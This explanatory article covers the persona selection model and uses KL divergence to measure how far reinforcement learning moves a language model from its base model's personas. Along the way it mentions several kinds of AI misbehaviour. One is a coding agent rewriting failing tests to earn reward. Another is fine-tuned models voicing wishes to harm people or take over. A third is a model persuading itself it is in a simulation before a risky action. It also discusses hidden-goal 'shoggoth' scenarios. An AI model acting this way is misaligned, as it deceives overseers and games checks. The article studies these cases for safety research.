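# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base model's personas

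## What it means for a trained model to stay within its personas

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. A growing share of post-training is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on scores given to its own outputs. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning moves a model from the characters the base model could already imitate.

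The model learns those characters from its training text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people, so a network cannot predict it well without keeping track of who is speaking and what they want. For example, many different characters could narrate a sentence that begins "My neighbour asked whether I had seen her missing cat, and I told her". A kindly pensioner in a memoir might continue "to come in while I found a torch", a swindler in a crime novel "that fifty pounds would bring it home", and a household robot in a science-fiction story "that a small mammal crossed the hall at 4:12". A base model can produce all of these, but the preceding text affects how likely each one is, so the swindler's line becomes more likely after the first page of a crime novel.

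A persona is a character of this sort, human or not, with its traits, aims and manner. In any given context, the base model in effect gives some personas more weight than others, and the personas and their weights together make up its persona distribution. A base model can serve as a rough assistant when given a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". It writes the Assistant's lines as it would write a character's lines in a play.

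Post-training changes how a model expresses its personas. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in example answers, as pretraining does with a much broader set of texts. Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. Instead, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program or the known answer to a maths problem. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. If the check covers only the answer, the chain of thought can take whatever form leads to correct answers most often.

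A supervised fine-tuning example usually has an author, so imitating it moves the model towards a character who would write that way. A reward contains no information about a character, because a correct answer scores the same whether or not any character would have reached it that way. But reinforcement can only strengthen what the model produces, and at the start of training everything it produces comes from the characters it already has.

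### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, is the most careful statement so far of the idea that post-training mostly chooses among existing characters. They credit the idea to earlier writers and set it out in four steps. First, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training works like evidence, so training on an answer adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer and takes weight from those that predict the opposite. Third, the result is a new distribution over Assistant personas, so chance and context still affect which Assistant appears in a given conversation. Fourth, the way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what the Assistant, as the trained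 model represents it, would do.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the updating. Suppose the model starts with 90% of its weight on a careful Assistant, 8% on a careless one and 2% on a malicious one, and that these would put a security hole in a simple program with probability 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. Training on one program with such a hole multiplies each weight by the matching probability. After rescaling, the careful Assistant has about 6% of the weight, the careless one 27% and the malicious one 67%. Training that only changes the weights in this way is selection. It adds no new characters, so a character that starts with zero weight stays at zero.

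Real models do something similar. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the models taking on the persona of someone who would plant security holes, who is likely to be malicious. They add that the effect goes away if the user asks for insecure code, because complying with a request isn't evidence of malice. But this explanation came after the result, so it is weaker support for their view than a prediction made in advance. If the models had stayed benign, a supporter could have explained that too, by pointing out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers.

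The theory is also narrower than its name might suggest. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training teaches new capabilities. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knows the syntax Claude uses to call outside tools, and on their account the model learns that the Assistant knows it. They do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model always stays in character, or that it simulates the Assistant well. They attribute many un-human mistakes to poor simulation. They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's behaviour.

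The theory makes an allowance for capabilities, so a model that proves a theorem no human could prove does not refute it. The theory limits character, meaning the aims and dispositions behind the behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes post-training as refining the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". The persona constraint is a stricter version for reinforcement learning, under which what a model learns, including its goals, stays within what its base model's personas could have. Testing this constraint requires a numerical limit in place of "roughly".

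### How much the personas explain

Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views on how complete their theory is.

- **Operating system.** The trained network is still a neutral engine that runs simulations, and everything goal-directed in its output belongs to the simulated characters. Post-training may add something light, such as a filter on certain content, but no new agent.
- **Router.** Post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to run, for example one that swaps characters whenever the user seems to be getting bored. The swapping can serve a goal that none of the personas has, such as keeping the user engaged, while each stretch of text still reads like some persona, and this makes a router hard to catch by measurement.
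- **Shoggoth.** The network itself, which the image casts as an alien creature behind a mask, has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to further them. Knowing the Assistant's character is then not enough to predict the system, since in unfamiliar conditions the creature could drop the mask.

The persona constraint holds under the first view but not the last. The router is harder to classify because all its parts are personas, but its goal doesn't belong to any of them.

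An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with other tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, the trained model still leaned towards the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. So the trained model is no longer a pure predictor of text, but both views can explain why. The tilt could come from the network's own preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests, or from the Assistant's traits carrying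 over to other characters, which is compatible with the operating system view.

### Why personas might last

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no persona behind it. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different.

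The first reason Marks and colleagues give for expecting a trained model to stay within its base model's personas is that post-training may teach little that is new. A base model can write good code but often writes bad code, because bad code is common in its training text, and post-training draws out the ability it already has. They cite a finding by Guo and colleagues that supports this view, that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. But they also cite Donoway and colleagues, who found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as post-training grows, since more training gives new mechanisms more opportunity to form and makes the model less like its base.

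The second reason is that reusing personas is an easy way to do well in post-training. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate agents with many different goals in many different situations. Post-training then rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Neural networks, they argue, tend to adapt existing mechanisms before developing new ones, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

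Marks and colleagues are less sure how far additional reinforcement learning would weaken this second reason. It might do so if developers trained models for roles that no character resembles, such as reading raw genomic data or running hundreds of scattered factories at once. But each generation of AI assistants leaves traces in the text the next one trains on, so the stock of AI characters keeps growing. Marks and colleagues add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that their theory's predictions did not seem to get any worse, though they have no measurements to support this impression.

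### Whether strong reinforcement learning breaks the picture

Critics think the persona picture fails once reinforcement learning is strong enough, and they point first to the chain of thought. Under heavy pressure for reward, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less accurate account of how it reached its answer. The critics argue that if training only shifted probability from one character to another, the reasoning should still read like a character's. They accept that weak reinforcement learning may look like selection, because it rewards traits many characters have, such as being careful, concise or deferential. Strong reinforcement learning favours any strategy that scores well, whether or not a human-like character would use it. There should be a transition somewhere between the two, and the critics ask where it lies and how anyone could measure it.

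Unreadable reasoning doesn't necessarily show that a model has left its personas. Marks and colleagues would expect the chain of thought to stay readable only if the model treats it as the Assistant's own thinking. If the model treats it as working that helps to produce the Assistant's answer, their theory makes no prediction about it, and the model could produce unreadable reasoning while its answers still come from an ordinary persona.

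*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that it fails for ASI. The essay compares a base model to a market of small predictors, in which those that have predicted text well have the most influence. Selecting a persona shifts influence between predictors that already have a lot of it, so a few examples are enough. But pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so the model has no influential predictor of one to select. A model that reasons beyond human level will need concepts that none of the characters in its training text had, and reinforcement learning will have to build the circuits for them. A kind character knows not to kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine, but it has no settled view on a choice between things that no human has ever thought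 about. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to extend the character's values as human reflection would.

To illustrate the worry with invented numbers, suppose a model's reasoning is on average as clever as the writing of someone with an IQ of 160, but by chance some attempts come out at 200 and others at 120. Circuits that learned to predict human writers would fit the 120 attempts well and the 200 attempts badly, since almost nobody writes at that level. If training rewards the 200 attempts, each round would weaken these circuits relative to newer ones.

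One reply in the comments on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is that the motives and quirks strengthened earlier in post-training will mostly persist. On this view, becoming superintelligent does not itself change a model's character, and an assistant that feigned virtue and turns on people once it has power had that character already. *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* (2026) supplies a mechanism, in which rewarding an output also strengthens the motives that made it likely. Its main evidence is a set of experiments in which a model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to answer other questions like a nineteenth-century writer. These experiments are good evidence that narrow training can shift a whole character, but much weaker evidence about what survives a long run of RLVR, because none of them included one.

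Both sides can accept that strong reinforcement learning builds new circuits, but they disagree about whether those circuits give the model new goals or only make it better at pursuing its old ones. A measurement that doesn't separate goals from skill will not settle this.

In *RL creates split personas*, Jan Betley (2026) suggests that a model ends up adopting whichever persona earns reward in the context at hand. If some training tasks reward cheating, each one teaches the model both that cheating is fine in general and that it is fine in tasks like this one. Other training cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the narrow one. Betley offers this as a framing and reports no new experiments. His example is Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that wrote in its reasoning that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the internet it saw were real, and then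 convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If he is right, a model could look close to its base model's helpful characters in ordinary conversation and far from them in a hard coding task, and an average over both would hide the difference.

### The kinds of measurement

KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from those of an earlier reference model, which may be the base model or a partly post-trained version. Likelihood under the base model, often given as perplexity, measures the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's text. Persona directions are patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in pretraining still steer the model after post-training. Legibility tests check whether a reader can still follow the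 chain of thought. Human-plausibility ratings record whether judges think a person, or a familiar kind of character, would have acted as the model did.

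## Defining distance from a set of personas

A trained model and its base model both assign a probability to any piece of text, so one way to compare them is to compare those probabilities. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each output for each prompt. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outputs y, the formula is

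KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible output. Each term compares how likely an output is under P and under Q, and it counts in proportion to how often P produces that output. The total is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The order of P and Q matters. KL(policy ‖ base) averages over text the policy generates, so it is large when the policy generates things the base model finds very unlikely, but it is barely affected by what the policy has stopped generating. KL(base ‖ policy) averages over the base model's text and is large when the policy has dropped things the base model generates. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that pretraining works in this second direction. It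 minimises the divergence from the training text to the model, which pushes the model to cover every kind of writer in that text. KL(policy ‖ base) is the useful direction for finding out whether reinforcement learning has added anything to the base model's characters.

### The base model as a mixture

Distance from a set of personas requires a formula for the set. Kang and colleagues treat a base model as a mixture of speakers, and *PICLe* (2024), a method for drawing a chosen persona out of a model, uses the same decomposition. In symbols,

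p(y | x) = Σ w(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where x is the prompt, z is a persona, w(z | x) is the weight the base model gives that persona after reading the prompt, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that this persona would write y. Generating text then amounts to drawing a persona at random according to the weights and writing as that persona. A longer prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, because it is evidence about who is speaking.

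Selection, in these terms, replaces the weights w with new weights v and leaves every p(y | x, z) as it was. This gives two different distances. The distance from the base model's default behaviour is KL(policy ‖ base), with the original weights. The distance from the persona set is the smallest divergence that any choice of weights can achieve:

minimum over v of KL( policy ‖ Σ v(z) × p(y | x, z) )

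A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A coding agent finds a failing test and can repair the program, ask the user, or rewrite the test so that it passes. Persona 1, an independent engineer, does these with probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Persona 2, a deferential one, has (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The base model gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its own probabilities are (0.73, 0.22, 0.05). Here are three policies that training might produce:

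| Policy | Repair, ask, rewrite | Nats from the base model | Nats from the persona set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to persona 2 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rewrites tests more often | 0.58, 0.17, 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Always repairs | 1, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Ranking these policies from closest to furthest from the base model would put the most persona-like one last. The policy identical to persona 2 is the furthest from the base model, even though it only selects an existing persona. The policy that rewrites tests is the closest, but reweighting the personas cannot bring the set any closer to it, because both personas, and therefore all mixtures of them, rewrite tests 5% of the time.

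The minimum KL divergence from the true source to a set of distributions is also the fastest average rate, in nats per observation, at which a test can gain evidence against the whole set at once. Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës (2023) restate and extend this theorem in *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics*. In the example, someone watching the policy that rewrites tests could gain up to about 0.23 nats per action on average against the hypothesis that its actions come from some mixture of the two personas. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, enough to keep false alarms below 5%, takes 3 nats, or about 13 independent actions. If the policy is identical to persona 2, no valid test gains evidence on average.

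The distance depends heavily on which personas the set includes. Suppose the base model can also play a cheat with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). A mixture of roughly 70% persona 1, 6% persona 2 and 24% cheat reproduces the policy that rewrites tests, so that policy's distance from the set falls to zero, even if the cheat's weight in the base model is only one in a million. If characters who each write one exact text and nothing else also count as personas, every policy is inside the set. A claim about distance from the persona set is therefore uninformative unless it states the minimum weight a persona needs to be included.

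Nobody has a complete list of a base model's personas, but a researcher can approximate the set by prompting the base model to play many characters, then find the mixture of them that best fits the policy. Kang and colleagues warn that a few demographic traits leave a character badly underspecified, and they get better results from life stories or samples of a person's dialogue. Because any such search covers only part of the set, it can overestimate the distance but, apart from sampling error, can't underestimate it. A small measured distance is therefore good evidence that the policy is near the set, while a large one may only mean that the search missed the right character.

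### A ceiling on the cost of selection

The mixture formula implies a limit on how far selection can move a model from its base. The base model's probability for any text is a sum of terms, one per persona, and none of them is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as any single term:

p(y | x) ≥ w(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Dividing and taking logarithms shows that ln( p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) ) is at most ln(1/w). The KL divergence from persona z to the base model is the average of that quantity over the persona's own text, so it can't exceed ln(1/w) either. Selecting a persona of weight w therefore produces a total KL divergence of at most ln(1/w) nats, regardless of the length of y.

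*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives this inequality as a basic property of mixtures. The inequality explains why a mixture soon learns to predict whichever source is producing the data. Its application to personas is deduced from the mixture assumption, not from experiments on language models.

The ceiling is 6.9 nats for a persona with a weight of one in a thousand, and 20.7 nats for one with a weight of one in a billion. Both are small compared with the divergence that can build up over a long text. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) defines the KL divergence over a whole text as the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the tokens before it. A policy that differs from its base model by only 0.02 nats per token therefore passes 6.9 nats after about 345 tokens and reaches 40 nats after 2,000.

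If the total has a ceiling, the average per token must shrink as the text gets longer. This happens because the base model's predictions are conditioned on the earlier text. Suppose the agent in the example meets one failing test after another and behaves as persona 2 throughout. The first action adds 0.95 nats to the total. That action is evidence of which persona is acting, so the second adds only 0.54 nats and the third 0.29, and the total never passes ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The policy that rewrites tests a quarter of the time adds at least 0.225 nats with every action, because no amount of evidence about the two personas helps to predict it. Its total passes 2.3 nats by the eleventh action.

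The same reasoning covers policies that match no persona exactly. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, a 2020 book, proves a version for data from any source, in which the loss of a mixture exceeds the loss of any component by at most ln(1/w). For a language model this means

KL(policy ‖ base) ≤ KL(policy ‖ persona z) + ln(1/w)

and the inequality is most useful in reverse. A policy that is 40 nats from its base model over a text must be at least 33 nats from every persona with a weight of one in a thousand or more, and from every mixture of such personas. For selection alone to explain the 40 nats, the chosen persona's weight would have to be no more than about 4 in a billion billion. So a researcher who can only measure distance from the base model still gets a lower bound on distance from the more common personas.

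The ceiling holds even if the divergence comes late in a conversation. A swindler and an honest shopkeeper may talk alike until the first sentence about money, where all the divergence from selecting the swindler then occurs. The ceiling applies separately to each conversation because a new prompt resets the weights. A policy that always plays a persona of weight one in a thousand can therefore diverge by up to 6.9 nats in every conversation.

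Personas probably also vary in degree, such as in how kind or formal they are, and no exact degree of kindness has a weight of its own. Hutter gives the corresponding result for a family of sources with d adjustable quantities, where the limit on the total grows in proportion to (d/2) times the logarithm of the length. With ten such quantities, going from 200 to 2,000 tokens raises the limit by about 11.5 nats. The limit per token still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

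After a few hundred tokens, the base model has settled on one character, so divergence rises sharply again when a router, the simple mechanism for swapping personas described earlier, unexpectedly switches to another. Repeated swaps can push the total past any ceiling that applies to a single persona. If a researcher instead fitted new weights at every token, the same router would have a distance of zero. Fitting one set of weights to the whole text is therefore the stricter test, and the one that could detect a router.

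Early evidence on where in a response the divergence occurs partly supports selection. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared two base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the divergence peaks within the first two tokens and stays small afterwards. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of an opening that ends in "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. A model that always used that opening and otherwise wrote as the base model does would diverge from the base model by only about 2 nats. Using a related measure, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, also found that divergence is highest near the start, but with a smaller rise near the end and scattered peaks throughout. A single choice of character at the start explains those later peaks less well. Low divergence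 after the opening is also not enough to support selection, since 0.02 nats per token looks small on a graph but still exceeds the ceiling.

### Where the mixture assumption is weak

Sharpening, which means concentrating probability on outputs the base model already favours, can exceed the ceiling without introducing anything a persona would not do. For example, the policy in the table that always repairs the program does what persona 1 usually does, but it is 0.22 nats from the set because persona 1 is less consistent, and the distance grows by that amount with every action. A model that has only become more predictable could therefore appear, by this measure, to have left its personas.

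New formats have a similar effect. If a tool call contains 20 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.01, the first call adds 92 nats to the measured distance, far above the ceiling for any plausible persona. Later calls add less because the base model can copy the pattern from earlier in the text. None of this is evidence about the model's goals, so a fair test would leave such tokens out or show the base model the format first.

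The ceiling also assumes that the base model infers the speaker perfectly. A real network only approximates Bayes' rule and may never assign all its probability to the right character. If it kept 2% of its weight on the wrong characters at every token, pure selection could add up to 0.02 nats per token to the measured distance indefinitely, enough to account for all 40 nats in the earlier example. Interpreting a steady 0.02 nats per token as a departure from the personas therefore requires knowing how quickly the base model identifies a character it can certainly play. One way to test this is to have the base model write as a known character, then remove the character's description and measure how the model's loss per token on that text falls with position.

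Training may change how a persona acts as well as how often it appears. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) builds on the persona selection model and divides behaviour into choosing a persona for the task (persona selection) and turning that persona into a series of actions (persona realization). Its training method adjusts both. Marks and colleagues call the strict view that training only reweights hypotheses about who is writing "fine-tuning = conditioning", and they consider it somewhat too strong. One reason is that trained networks contain some internal features that their base models lack, although in one of the studies they cite these made up less than 1% of the total. It is not known whether such features extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

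### What reinforcement learning with a penalty converges to

Many reinforcement learning methods include KL divergence in the training objective. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ reference), where the reference is usually the model at the start of training and β sets how much reward it takes to justify moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution:

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

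Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that the solution is optimal, we substitute it into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the solution. Since β ln Z is fixed, the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest, which happens when the policy equals the solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for an agent's complete trajectories.

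Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward and loses the variety of the reference model.

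This resembles the updating in the persona selection model, but the formula reweights individual outputs rather than whole personas. In a mixture, it multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over that persona's outputs, so personas whose outputs get more reward gain weight. It also shifts probability towards rewarded outputs within each persona, which persona selection does not allow. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive the first effect for a reward of 0 or 1, with "styles" in place of personas. A style that gives the right answer with probability μ has its weight multiplied by 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ before rescaling. They describe the separation of style from reasoning as a simplification, because real models may mix the two.

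To see the difference in the failing-test example, suppose the bug is too hard to repair, so that only rewriting the test earns a reward of 1, and let β be 0.54. The formula then multiplies the probability of rewriting by about 6.4 and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The result, to within rounding, is (0.58, 0.17, 0.25), the policy in the table that lies 0.23 nats from the set. Neither persona gains weight, because both started out equally likely to rewrite the test. The whole change comes from each persona becoming more likely to do so.

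If asking the user earns the reward instead, the same β gives (0.335, 0.642, 0.023). This policy is further from the base model, at 0.41 nats, but only 0.01 nats from the persona set. Persona 2 asks the user and persona 1 mostly does not, so the outcome looks almost like selection. How closely reinforcement learning resembles selection therefore depends on whether the existing personas differ in the rewarded behaviour.

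Reweighting outputs also has a ceiling. If a base model solves a problem with probability μ, a policy that produces only the base model's correct solutions, with the same relative probabilities, is exactly ln(1/μ) nats from the base. For a problem the base model solves once in a thousand attempts, that is 6.9 nats, the same as the ceiling for a persona with a weight of one in a thousand. A total below the ceiling therefore can't show that training selected a persona, because training may only have filtered for correct answers. A total well above it is evidence against both explanations, unless sharpening, new formats or poor inference accounts for the excess.

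Current training often departs from the formula. The agent training in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses no penalty for distance from a reference model and runs for only 20 updates. Without a penalty, the theoretical optimum is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, but training usually stops long before it gets there. Even when developers use a penalty, it may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy reaches a given KL divergence. The formula describes where one kind of training would end up, so researchers have to measure how far an actual policy has moved.

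### Which model to measure from

Studies measure distance from different kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues penalise distance from a policy they have already fine-tuned on descriptions of the target persona. Oh and colleagues start their controlled experiments from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it has already been post-trained as an assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that an instruction-tuned model no longer has a simple description as a mixture of human speakers, so the ceiling is less justified when such a model is the reference.

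KL divergence also does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A policy can be close to its instruction-tuned reference, and the reference close to the base model, while the policy's divergence from the base model is much larger than the sum of the two. The persona constraint concerns the base model's personas, so a test of it has to measure from the base model. The last checkpoint before reinforcement learning is the better reference for measuring only how much reinforcement learning changed the model.

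"The base model" can mean any of several checkpoints. Many developers follow general pretraining with mid-training, which continues text prediction on selected data that may include worked reasoning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they check a step, through the training stages of the open model OLMo-3. The word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. Compared with the pretraining checkpoint, the trained model has picked up a habit that was almost absent, whereas the finished base model already had the habit and used it less often.

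Kou and colleagues also examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models without the habit of writing "wait". In 17 of them, the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, although accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The word usually came from training data rather than reward. This fits selection reasonably well, but the use of one word is limited evidence about a whole persona.

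Mid-training text can also come from other models. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, which helps explain why reinforcement learning favoured that opening. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, "Chicken" became an effective way to start a solution. Some of the AI characters that reinforcement learning can select may therefore come from models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

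Ordinary pretraining has the same problem on a larger scale. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Developers filter what they collect, so the share in a training set may differ. But if reinforcement learning gave a model a disposition that no human character had, and that model's writing reached the web, the next base model could learn the disposition as one more persona. If a model trained from that base showed the disposition, it would pass a test of the persona constraint, even though the disposition originally came from reward.

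One safeguard is to add a second reference model whose training text ends before late 2022. Older base models are weaker, though, and assign low probability to recent text for reasons unrelated to personas, such as unfamiliar names and events, so distances measured from them will be larger for all text. The comparison is more informative if the researcher also scores recent human writing on the same subjects and measures how much further away the policy's text is.

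## KL divergence from the base model

The sum in the formula for KL(policy ‖ base) runs over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. They generate responses with the policy and compute the probability each model gives to every token in them. For each token, they subtract the log of the base model's probability from the log of the policy's. Adding these differences over each response and averaging over many responses gives the estimate in nats per response. Dividing by the number of tokens gives nats per token.

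A single response can have a negative total, because the base model may happen to give it a higher probability than the policy does. Only the average over many responses approaches the true value. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by comparing the two models' full distributions at every position, instead of only the probabilities of the tokens that came up. A cheaper option, which *Sparse but Critical* uses during training, is the k3 estimator. If r is the base model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate for that token is

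r − 1 − ln r

Over the policy's own samples, r averages 1, so adding r − 1 to the log difference doesn't change its average, but it stops any single estimate from being negative. For example, suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The plain log difference is 1.61 for the first token and −0.59 for the second. The k3 estimates are 0.81 and 0.21. Both pairs average 0.51 nats, the true divergence, but the k3 pair varies much less.

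The k3 estimator can badly underestimate the KL divergence of a policy that has sharpened. The coding agent from the earlier example, which always repairs the program, is 0.31 nats from its base model. Every sample from it is a repair, with r = 0.73, so k3 gives 0.04 nats, about a seventh of the true value. The average of r reaches 1 only if the samples sometimes include the outputs the policy has nearly abandoned, which a sharpened policy almost never produces. The plain log difference or the full distributions are safer for testing the persona constraint, since sharpening is one of the effects the test has to detect.

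Papers also differ in whether they report nats per token or per response. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) lists divergences from 0.4 to about 1,255, which must be totals for whole responses because a single token could not plausibly contribute that much. The ceiling on selection applies to totals, and long responses can easily exceed it. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a version of Olmo-3-7B trained by reinforcement learning wrote an average of 9,408 tokens per response, compared with 4,625 for its base model. Over 9,408 tokens, an average of about 0.0007 nats per token adds up to 6.9 nats, the ceiling for a persona with a weight of one in a thousand.

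### Direction and prompts

Researchers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "forward KL" for KL(base ‖ policy), while Wang and colleagues use it for KL(policy ‖ base).

The difference matters because the ceiling on selection holds only for KL(policy ‖ base). In the failing-test example, KL(policy ‖ base) never exceeds 2.3 nats for a policy identical to the deferential persona 2, no matter how many tests there are. KL(base ‖ policy) is measured on text from the base model, which plays the independent persona 1 nine times out of ten. The policy gives most of that text a low probability at every step, whatever text came before, because it can no longer play persona 1. KL(base ‖ policy) therefore grows by about 1.26 nats per action and reaches about 25 nats after 20 actions. A large value is not evidence against selection,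 because it may only mean that training dropped a common persona.

The result also depends on the prompts. The change will usually be largest on prompts from the training task, where reward acted directly. Ordinary chat on other subjects is better for detecting a change in the Assistant's general character. Text the Assistant did not write, such as an encyclopedia article or a user's message, can show whether training changed the network beyond the Assistant.

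Even the wording around a question can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B on maths problems using one prompt template and then tested it with two. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained model got 95% right with the training template and 36% with a template that asked for the answer in a box. Supplying an opening that ends in "Okay" raised accuracy with the second template to 95%. These results measure accuracy, not divergence, but they show that much of what training changed was tied to one template. A KL estimate from that template alone would therefore be of little use for judging the model's behaviour elsewhere.

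Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. They scored how closely a trained model matched its starting model in which paragraphs produced similar activity, with 1 meaning a full match. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task therefore left how the model processed unrelated text mostly intact, at least in a small model.

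The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues also used text outside the Assistant's own lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, while its base model typically stays near 50%. If we rescale Sonnet's two probabilities to sum to 1 and take the base model as exactly even, KL(policy ‖ base) at that token is 0.63 nats and KL(base ‖ policy) is 1.56 nats.

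If the base model gives each side of a coin a probability of 0.5, KL(policy ‖ base) can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however strongly the policy prefers one side. The experiment is informative because a pure predictor's answer is known in advance, so any consistent preference for one side needs an explanation. Prompts like this should be reported separately, because averaging them with ordinary text would hide the result. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.63 nats at one token adds only about 0.0006 nats to the average.

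KL can also be small when a model's character has changed in ways the chosen text doesn't bring out, and persona directions in a model's activations may have little effect on its next-token predictions. A low KL on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a persona is unchanged.

### What KL predicts about forgetting

Most research on distance from a starting model is about how much the model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with different settings. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.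 Both methods reached similar performance on the new task, but benchmark scores hardly changed after reinforcement learning and fell much more after SFT.

To find out what predicts this loss, the researchers built a toy version that they could train to completion many times. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different output distributions were therefore equally correct, as they are for most questions put to a language model. They measured forgetting by the drop in accuracy on clothing.

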